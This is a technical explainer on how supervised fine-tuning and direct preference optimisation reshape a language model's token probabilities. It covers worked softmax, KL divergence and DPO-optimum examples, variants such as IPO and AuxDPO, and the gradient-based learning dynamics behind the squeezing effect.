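# How instruction tuning and preference optimisation change token probabilities in language models

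## Next-token probabilities and the two training methods

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A chatbot produces an answer by drawing one token according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process until it draws a special marker that ends the response. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network learns only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens of web pages, papers, code and other text. This produces a base model, which further training turns into an assistant. Two widely used methods for this further training are instruction tuning, which uses example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer.

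Both methods change token probabilities, and anyone who has a model's weights can compute those probabilities before and after training. It is less clear how much comparing them reveals about what tuning has done to the model. A model may become more likely to start a response with "Certainly" without having learned anything about the world, and a change on one set of prompts may not predict what happens on others.

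### From text to probabilities

For a given text, the network computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero, and the division makes the values add up to one. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

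Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens, rather than the tens of thousands or more in a real one, and the prompt is "Is the museum open on Mondays?" Training then raises the logit of "Yes" by one and leaves the other logits unchanged.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 0.644 | 4 | 0.831 |
| No | 2 | 0.237 | 2 | 0.112 |
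| Maybe | 1 | 0.087 | 1 | 0.041 |
| End marker | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.015 |

The probabilities of "No", "Maybe" and the end marker each fall by about half, although their logits have not changed. The probabilities of all tokens must sum to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the rest.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and all earlier response tokens. If the untrained model gives the end marker a probability of 0.9 after "Yes", then the response "Yes" has probability 0.644 × 0.9 = 0.58. This product shrinks quickly with length, and a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 in 100 billion billion. Researchers therefore add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives the same response a score of 200 × ln 0.8 = −44.6.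 Long responses get low totals simply because they have more tokens, which makes it hard to compare answers of different lengths.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average negative log-probability, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. For the "before" column, this is 0.644 × 0.440 + 0.237 × 1.440 + 0.087 × 2.440 + 0.032 × 3.440, or about 0.95. For the "after" column, it is 0.60. With four tokens, entropy ranges from 0, when the model is certain of the next token, to ln 4, or 1.39, when it spreads its probability evenly.

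KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$. Let $p$ be the distribution after training and $q$ the one before. Training raised the log-probability of "Yes" by 0.255 and lowered that of every other token by 0.745, so the divergence is 0.831 × 0.255 − 0.169 × 0.745 = 0.086. Two equal distributions would give zero. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.10 because the average is then taken over the old probabilities, so a reported KL divergence is hard to interpret without knowing its direction.

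### Instruction tuning

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. The line between base and tuned models is not sharp, though. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose datasets and intermediate checkpoints are all public. They mixed instruction data and worked-out reasoning into a late phase of base training to prepare the model for the training that followed.

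Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data are pairs of a prompt and a response that the developers want the model to imitate. People may write the responses, but other models now often do: most of the SFT answers for the Olmo 3 reasoning models came from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For one example, the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

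where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities it computes with them, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the example response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before it. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the examples in the dataset. In words, the loss is the negative log-probability of the example response. If the example begins with "Yes", that token contributes 0.44 to the loss before training and 0.19 after.

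At each position, the target assigns probability one to the token in the example and zero to every other token. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that this target is rigid, since the example token is rarely the only good continuation.

Prompt tokens are part of the model's input but normally do not count in the loss, though excluding them is not always the best choice. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, compared ordinary instruction tuning with a variant that also trains on the instructions. On response tokens alone, the variant fitted the training examples less closely but did better on examples from another dataset, which Shi interprets as less overfitting. The gain was largest when the instructions were long and the answers short.

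Computing the loss requires scoring a fixed text token by token, a procedure called teacher forcing. The model assigns each token a probability based on the earlier tokens in the example, not on tokens it has generated itself. If the example runs "Yes, until five" and the model would have begun with "No", training still scores "until" as the continuation of "Yes,". A mask hides later tokens from each position, so the network can score the whole response in one pass. The method works for any text, and researchers use it to measure the log-probability of answers that a model would almost never write. It does not show how the model would continue from its own first words if they differed from the example.

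### Direct preference optimisation

The older way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first run SFT. They then collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average reward minus a penalty, which is a coefficient β times the KL divergence of the current model from the SFT model. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

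Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Each item of data is a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. For each response, DPO compares the model's log-probability with that of a reference model, a frozen copy that usually comes straight from SFT:

$$\Delta_c = \ln \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x), \qquad \Delta_r = \ln \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$$

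The loss for one pair is then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's probabilities, $\beta$ is a positive number that the developers set, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which maps any number to a value between zero and one. As in SFT, training lowers the average loss over the dataset. It computes all four log-probabilities by teacher forcing and again counts only response tokens.

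When the model starts as a copy of the reference model, $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are both zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −50. If training raises the chosen response to −48 and lowers the rejected one to −53, the gap between them widens by 5 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47. If the chosen response instead drops to −54 and the rejected one to −59, the gap also widens by 5 and the loss is still 0.47, even though the chosen response is now about fifty times less likely than it was at the start. The SFT loss, by contrast, falls only if the example responses become more likely overall.

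In the RLHF objective, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO computes no KL divergence, and β instead scales the gap inside the logistic function. To bring $\sigma$ to 0.9, the gap must widen by 22 when β is 0.1 but by only 4.4 when β is 0.5. Past that point the loss is nearly flat and a pair has little further effect, so a large β tends to keep the model near its reference. Values of β from different projects are not directly comparable. Ettinger and colleagues set β to 5, but they first divide $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ by the lengths of the two responses. For a response of 500 tokens, a change of one in its total log-probability therefore carries a weight of 0.01.

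The formula does not specify where the responses come from. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both and people label them. Data produced by the model itself are called on-policy, and data from people or other models are called off-policy. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, note that the model probably assigns low probability to both responses in an off-policy pair. They argue that this changes what happens when training lowers the probability of the rejected one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes preference data that included responses sampled from the laboratory's own development models. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, the same laboratory took every chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and every rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters.

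Ettinger and colleagues used those pairs to compare the two losses, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. They guess that the chosen answers were worse than what the model had already trained on, so imitating them did harm, but the contrast with much weaker answers was still informative. These benchmark scores come from a development model and do not show which probabilities changed, but they do rule out treating DPO as SFT on good answers with a small correction.

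### Where the methods stand in current pipelines

Olmo 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR the model generates its own attempts at a task, and an automatic check scores them, for example by comparing them with the correct final answer. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million SFT examples, 150,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts. For some of those prompts, a language model graded the attempts instead of a strict check. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was about 600 times smaller in DPO than in SFT. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty. In a test with one run per setting, the average score on ten benchmarks was 70.1 for SFT alone, 72.7 for SFT with DPO, 71.9 for SFT with RLVR, and 74.1 for all three stages. Differences of a point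 or two between single runs are weak evidence, though the ordering fits the rest of the report.

Some recent training recipes omit DPO. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe SFT, then DPO, then RLVR as the standard open recipe of 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning became the main focus in 2025, and in 2026 developers began to train several specialist models and merge them by distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of others. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning, with no DPO. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) likewise describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on separate domains, then distillation. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check the result. Some still use DPO. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) went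 through one pass of off-policy DPO, on about 18,000 pairs, between distillation and later rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning. A model tuned in 2026 may well have been trained with SFT and reinforcement learning but not DPO, so findings about DPO do not automatically apply to it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which many later studies set out to test. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, by which they mean instruction tuning and preference training, then teaches "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

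LIMA is a version of LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, trained by SFT on exactly 1,000 examples and no preference data. Of these examples, 750 came from community forums and similar sources, and the researchers wrote most of the other 250 themselves. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants, using one answer per prompt from each model. They preferred LIMA's answer to GPT-4's, or saw no clear difference, in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model after SFT on 52,000 less carefully prepared examples.

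This is good evidence that a few examples can produce a competent assistant by the standards of spring 2023, but weaker evidence about knowledge. The raters judged which answer was better, which mixes content with style, and they still preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases. The results on conversation are harder to interpret. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no dialogues, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability was already there, but one could equally say that the model quickly learned to converse. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces much of the later dispute to this kind of vagueness, since the hypothesis leaves both "knowledge"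 and "capabilities" undefined.

In the LIMA training runs, the probability the model assigned to held-out answers was a poor guide to the quality of the answers it generated. As training went on, it assigned lower and lower probability to 2,000 held-out forum answers, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the answers it generated improved, as graded by ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final model by reading its answers to 50 prompts instead of relying on log-probability.

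## Theory: the distributions that the two objectives ask for

The distribution that minimises each loss follows from algebra alone. Training stops short of that distribution, and its result also depends on the path gradient descent takes, but the minimum shows how much of the distribution the data determine.

### Supervised fine-tuning copies the data

Take one context, meaning a prompt and the response tokens so far, and let $q_i$ be the share of training examples in which token $i$ comes next. The average SFT loss at that position splits into two parts:

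$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If ten examples share the museum prompt, and seven begin with "Yes" and three with "No", the optimal probabilities for the first token are 0.7 and 0.3, and no model can get the average loss on that token below 0.61. The same holds at every later position, so a perfect fit also reproduces the distribution of complete answers. This optimum does not favour better answers. If three of the ten writers were wrong about the museum, a model that fits the data perfectly is also wrong three times in ten.

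Instruction datasets rarely contain ten answers to one prompt. With a single answer, $q$ puts probability one on the example token, its entropy is zero, and the loss can approach zero. Softmax never outputs exactly one, so no finite set of logits minimises the loss. In the four-token vocabulary of the museum example, "Yes" needs a lead of 5.7 over each of the other logits to reach a probability of 0.99, and a lead of 10.3 to reach 0.9999. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would reproduce the one example answer to each training prompt, but the loss would not determine its output for any other prompt. Two things outside the loss formula make trained models more useful than this. Training ends early, and similar prompts share the same weights, which spreads probability over the answers to many related examples.

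Xie and colleagues propose replacing the rigid target with a mixture:

$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_y + (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi$$

Here $\delta_y$ is the distribution that puts all probability on the example token, $\tilde\pi$ is some distribution over alternatives, and $\gamma$, between zero and one, sets how much to trust the example. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of token $k$ is $p_k - Q_k$, so training stops changing the model once it matches the mixture. Several earlier methods instead multiply the loss on doubtful tokens by a weight $w$ below one. This is equivalent to using the model's current distribution as $\tilde\pi$, so the target changes as the model does. The slope becomes $w$ times the ordinary one, which changes the speed of training but not its end point, unless $w$ reaches zero. A popular choice for $w$ is the model's own probability for the example token, which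 nearly switches off learning where that probability is low. Xie and colleagues note that this includes cases where the model lacks the knowledge that SFT is supposed to add. Their version keeps that weight but takes $\tilde\pi$ partly from a teacher model, and it beat the alternatives across ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset.

### The optimum behind DPO

The derivation of DPO starts from the RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For one prompt, with $r(y)$ as the reward of response $y$:

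$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Dividing by β and writing $r(y)/\beta$ as the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ brings everything under one logarithm:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

The numerators are positive but do not add up to one. Let $Z$ be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

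$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back leaves

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \ln Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

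Suppose β is 0.5 and a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 0. The first response gets a factor of $e^2$, or 7.39, and the others get a factor of one. Multiplying each reference probability by its factor gives 3.69, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 4.19.

| Distribution | First | Second | Third | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective $J$ |
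|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All on the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Optimum | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The second and third responses keep their ratio of 3 to 2 because their rewards are equal. The optimum can depart further from the reference when β is smaller. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds against another response by 7.4 when β is 0.5, but by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The formula only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce, but the reweighting can range from mild to strong enough to make a very rare response the usual one.

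Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward through the optimum:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$. Only the difference in rewards matters, so $Z$, the intractable sum over all possible responses, cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training gives the DPO loss. In the example, the reward difference is 1, so people should prefer the first response to the second in 73% of comparisons. If people compare all three responses often enough, and answer at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the DPO loss is lowest when the responses have probabilities of exactly 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05.

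Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided the best-fitting rewards are finite. Whether the optima match also depends on which responses people compare and what the network can represent.

### One preference pair fixes only a ratio

If the dataset compares only the first response with the second, the loss depends on the gap $\Delta_c - \Delta_r$, which is 2 at the optimum. Since the reference probabilities are constants, this gap fixes only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, at about 12.3 to 1. A model that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.05, 0.004 and 0.946 has the same ratio, up to rounding, and therefore the same loss, but it almost always produces the third response, which nobody rated. The RLHF objective is 0.72 for the optimal distribution and −0.62 for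 this one, because its expected reward is much lower and it is far from the reference.

In this toy case, one well-measured comparison between the first response and the third would fix the remaining ratio and, because probabilities add up to one, the whole distribution. For real text, the possible responses vastly outnumber any set of comparisons. Pairs drawn from the reference model would eventually cover everything that model is likely to write, but a finite dataset covers only a small fraction of it. The loss does not exclude the bad solutions, though starting from a copy of the reference model and taking small steps may keep training away from them.

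The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that chosen and rejected responses can both lose probability to a third output. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this on Pythia-410M, a small open model. DPO lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 and that of rejected responses by 26.4, widening the gap between them by 14.5. The log-probability of the most likely output rose by 5.9.

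Some decline is expected even at the exact optimum. The change in log-probability, averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, equals minus the KL divergence of the reference from the new model, so it is negative whenever the two differ. In the three-response example the average is −0.43, even though the first response gained probability. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply this to the common practice of running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. If SFT works, the chosen responses are typical output of the reference model, so their log-probability must fall on average. In their experiments, chosen responses lost probability during DPO when SFT came first, and stayed above their starting level when it was skipped. A fall is therefore not necessarily a malfunction. But this result gives only the direction of the average change, and the lost probability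 may have gone to better answers or to rubbish.

### Preferences that are nearly certain

The gap in the example is finite because people disagree: 27% of them prefer the second response. If a share $p$ of people prefer the chosen response, the gap that fits best is

$$\Delta_c - \Delta_r = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β at 0.5, the gap is 2.0 for a share of 73%, 2.8 for 80% and 9.2 for 99%. At 100% it is infinite, and the optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero. Raising β shrinks every finite gap but not an infinite one, so the term that should keep the model near its reference has no effect where the labels are unanimous.

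Labels are often unanimous because each comparison has only a few of them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that even if 80% of people would prefer one response, a handful of judgements may all agree. Three judges would all choose the better response about half the time, and a single judge always produces a unanimous label. They suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise the separate reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO loses this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

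Their remedy, called identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds of a preference, which have no upper limit, with the preference probability, which cannot exceed one. Up to a constant factor, the loss for a pair is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ is a positive number in the role of β. The square penalises a gap that overshoots the target as well as one that falls short. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and people always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first a probability of one, whatever β is. IPO's optimum gives it 0.73 when τ is 0.5 and 0.52 when τ is 5, so the setting does what its name promises. In small simulations with three possible responses and one label for each pair, DPO put all the probability on the winner at every strength of regularisation they tried, while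 IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. They did not train a language model. Mouiche and Bahi did, and found that under IPO the chosen responses lost 1.0 in log-probability instead of 11.9, and unrelated responses 7.8 instead of 27.6.

IPO limits the gap between the compared responses but does not constrain how probability is distributed among the others. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, only two of which people compare, where infinitely many distributions minimise the IPO loss.

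Under DPO, the unbounded gap and the missing constraint together allow bad solutions. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses a dataset in which every response appears in just one pair and the model can set the probability of each response separately. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero and the chosen ones keep any positive probability. For the toy prompt, probabilities of 0.001, 0 and 0.999 are as good a solution as 0.999, 0 and 0.001. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues argue that this setting is closer to practice than it looks, since real datasets have one or a few labels per pair and models have billions of weights. A network cannot set each probability separately, because all responses share the same weights, so their result shows that bad solutions exist,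 not that training finds them. They propose first fitting a reward model and then training the language model so that β times its gap matches the difference in predicted rewards. With unbiased preference data, this performed about as well as DPO and IPO. With biased data, a more cautious version that hedges across several reward models did significantly better.

### When the network cannot represent the optimum

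These derivations all assume that the model can represent any distribution. A real network has finitely many weights, and raising the probability of one response may force another's down. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine what DPO does when no setting of the weights yields the optimum. An estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of answers it can return. They prove that DPO then picks the reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. These pair counts can therefore determine which reward DPO picks for a limited network, though they would not matter for a fully flexible model with enough comparisons of every kind.

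Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable number θ, which gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. The first response can become more likely only if the second, which has the highest reward, becomes less likely. Suppose almost all comparisons are between the first response and the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which makes the second response less likely even though hardly any comparisons include it. The table shows the result with β = 2, next to the result when almost all comparisons are between the first response and the second.

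| Response | Reward | Reference | Mostly first against third | Mostly first against second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Second | 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Third | 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.09 |

Both columns assume unlimited, honest labels and perfect optimisation, but training on the first dataset still makes the model worse and reverses the order of the two best responses. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not do this, because its objective includes the average reward over all three responses and it can always leave θ at zero.

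Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix for DPO, called AuxDPO, that adds a free parameter to the reward of each training response inside the loss. A penalty restricts these parameters to reward changes that would leave the RLHF optimum unchanged, so they can absorb the part of the true reward that the network cannot represent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, before preference training on a general dataset. It scored 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

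It is unclear whether misspecification explains those scores. Models have far more weights than there are preference pairs, as Fisch and colleagues stress, but far fewer than there are possible prompts and responses, a point made by Gopalan and colleagues. A large network may therefore fit every training pair and still be unable to represent the right reward everywhere else. That limit would affect how the model generalises, not its training loss. The extra numbers might also help simply by slowing the growth of the gap. The three-response example is mathematically sound, but the general theory covers only large β, where the model stays close to its reference.

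### From whole responses to single tokens

People label whole responses, but the model chooses one token at a time. *From r to Q* connects the two by treating the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state, and a value function $V$ gives the same for the state before the action. With the KL penalty included, the optimal model satisfies, at every token $a$ in state $s$ that leads to state $s'$,

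$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The left side is β times the token's change in log-probability. The right side is the immediate reward plus the change in value, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage. Summing the equation over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair start from the same prompt, so the prompt's value cancels when they are compared, which gives the ordinary DPO loss.

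The earlier example shows how credit divides. We assume that the first two responses begin with "Yes," and then differ in one further token, and that the third is the single token "No". We ignore end markers. Before any token, the value is β ln Z, or 0.72. After "Yes," it rises to 0.80, because the only rewarded response is still possible and "No" is not.

| Response | Credit for first token | Credit for second token | Total | Reward |
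|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Second | 0.09 | −0.80 | −0.72 | 0 |
| Third | −0.72 | | −0.72 | 0 |

The second response gets a little credit for its good start and all its blame at the token where it goes wrong. Each response's credits sum to its reward minus 0.72, up to rounding. These are the credits at the optimum, but comparing the first response with the second cannot determine all of them. "Yes," contributes equally to both responses, so it cancels. More generally, the loss depends only on sums over tokens, so any division of credit with the same totals fits a pair equally well. Sensible credit has to come from patterns across many pairs, such as a bad phrase that recurs in rejected answers.

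The evidence that DPO finds such credit is suggestive at best. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries of Reddit posts, then altered one correct summary by changing a salary of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level job to a management one. The per-token scores changed mainly at the altered words. However, they tested only a few hand-picked texts, with errors that a reader would also spot at once. In a larger test, they searched for high-probability responses by keeping five candidates at each step instead of one, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-preferred ones rose by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became very long and the share fell, which fits the idea that the log-probabilities encode an imperfect reward that a search can exploit.

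The theory implies that any language model's logits are an optimal Q-function for some reward, though possibly a strange one. But according to the later paper *ShiQ*, applying a Q-learning update directly to a language model's logits is ineffective. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn a Q-function and use it to guide the reference model because, they argue, DPO and similar methods can fail to remove shortcuts inherited from pre-training.

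Another response is to change the preference model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, argue that earlier token-level versions of DPO still assume a Bradley–Terry model of whole responses and spread its signal over the tokens. Their method, TBPO, assumes a Bradley–Terry model at each position. Given the two responses so far, the next token of the chosen response is preferable to the next token of the rejected one with a probability that depends on the difference between their scores. After the responses diverge, the two tokens follow different texts, so the normalising sums no longer cancel as they do in DPO. TBPO corrects for this with a weight at each position, equal to the normalising sum after the rejected text divided by the one after the chosen text. If the chosen response is already ahead, the weight is below one, and the current token gets less credit for the lead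 that earlier tokens built up. One variant estimates the sums with a small extra network, and another uses Q-values relative to the state's value, which turns the weight into a difference of KL divergences.

This gives TBPO an optimum for every position, whereas DPO's loss determines only totals over whole responses. The extra precision comes from the assumption that people's preferences break down token by token, since the labels still concern whole responses. An answer may lose because of one wrong date even if its other tokens are as good as the winner's or better, and the tenth word of one answer often does not correspond to the tenth word of another. Nguyen and colleagues report better alignment, steadier training and more varied output than DPO and earlier token-level methods on instruction following, summarisation, and helpfulness and harmlessness. Those results support TBPO as a training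 method, but they do not test the assumption about preferences.

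## Theory: how gradient steps move probability

Many distributions give the same DPO loss, so the one a model ends up with depends on the path training takes. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples fastest. The model uses the same weights for all prompts and responses, so a step taken for one response also changes the probabilities of others.

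### How an update on one text changes another

Ren and Sutherland work out how a single step on one text changes the model's predictions on another. Let $x_u$ be the text in the update and $x_o$ the text under observation, each consisting of a prompt and the response tokens so far. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the change in the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens is

$$\Delta \ln \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u)$$

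The residual, $G$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $x_u$. In SFT it equals the current probabilities minus the target, $\pi(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_y$, where $e_y$ is one for the example token $y$ and zero for every other token. If the model gives the example token a probability of 0.2, its entry in the residual is −0.8 and the step raises its logit. As that probability approaches one, the residual shrinks to zero.

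The similarity $K$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how logit changes at $x_u$ carry over to $x_o$. It is the product of two sets of gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the logits at the two texts. $K$ is large when the same weights matter for both texts and near zero when they do not, in which case the step hardly affects $x_o$. $K$ measures how similar the texts are to the network, which may differ from how similar they seem to a reader.

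The last factor, $A$, depends only on the current predictions at $x_o$ and converts logit changes into changes in log-probability. It takes each token's logit change and subtracts the average change over the vocabulary, weighted by current probabilities. A token's probability therefore rises only if its logit change is greater than that average.

Ren and Sutherland first illustrate the formula with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so a gradient step on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4. The formula also applies to language models because teacher forcing fixes the earlier tokens at each position in advance. For a response of many tokens, the contributions of all its positions add up.

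Suppose SFT trains on the museum question with the answer "Yes, until five". The step raises the probability of that answer directly and, through $K$, raises similar answers such as "Yes, it closes at five" by less. Other responses must lose probability in return. A random string of words gains almost nothing through $K$, so its probability should fall from the start. An answer to a different training question fares better, because SFT raises its probability on its own prompt and, through $K$, partly raises it on the museum question too. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why a tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

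### The squeezing effect

DPO has a residual for each response. At a position in the chosen response, with text $x_c$ before it and $c$ as its next token, and at a position in the rejected response, with $x_r$ and $r$ in the same roles, they are

$$G_c = \beta(1-a)\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_c) - e_c\big), \qquad G_r = \beta(1-a)\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_r) - e_r\big)$$

where $a = \sigma(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r))$. The update subtracts the effect of $G_r$ from that of $G_c$, so a DPO step is an SFT step on the chosen response combined with a reversed SFT step of equal strength on the rejected one. The common factor $1-a$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap widens, but slowly. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 5, both steps still have about three quarters of their initial strength.

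At a single position whose logits training can change independently, a reversed step of size $s$ against token $y$ adds $s(p - e_y)$ to the logits. This lowers the logit of $y$ by $s(1-p_y)$ and raises every other logit by $s$ times that token's probability. Lowering the logit of $y$ alone would increase all other probabilities by the same factor. The reversed step has the side effect of favouring the likeliest of the other tokens, because it raises their logits most.

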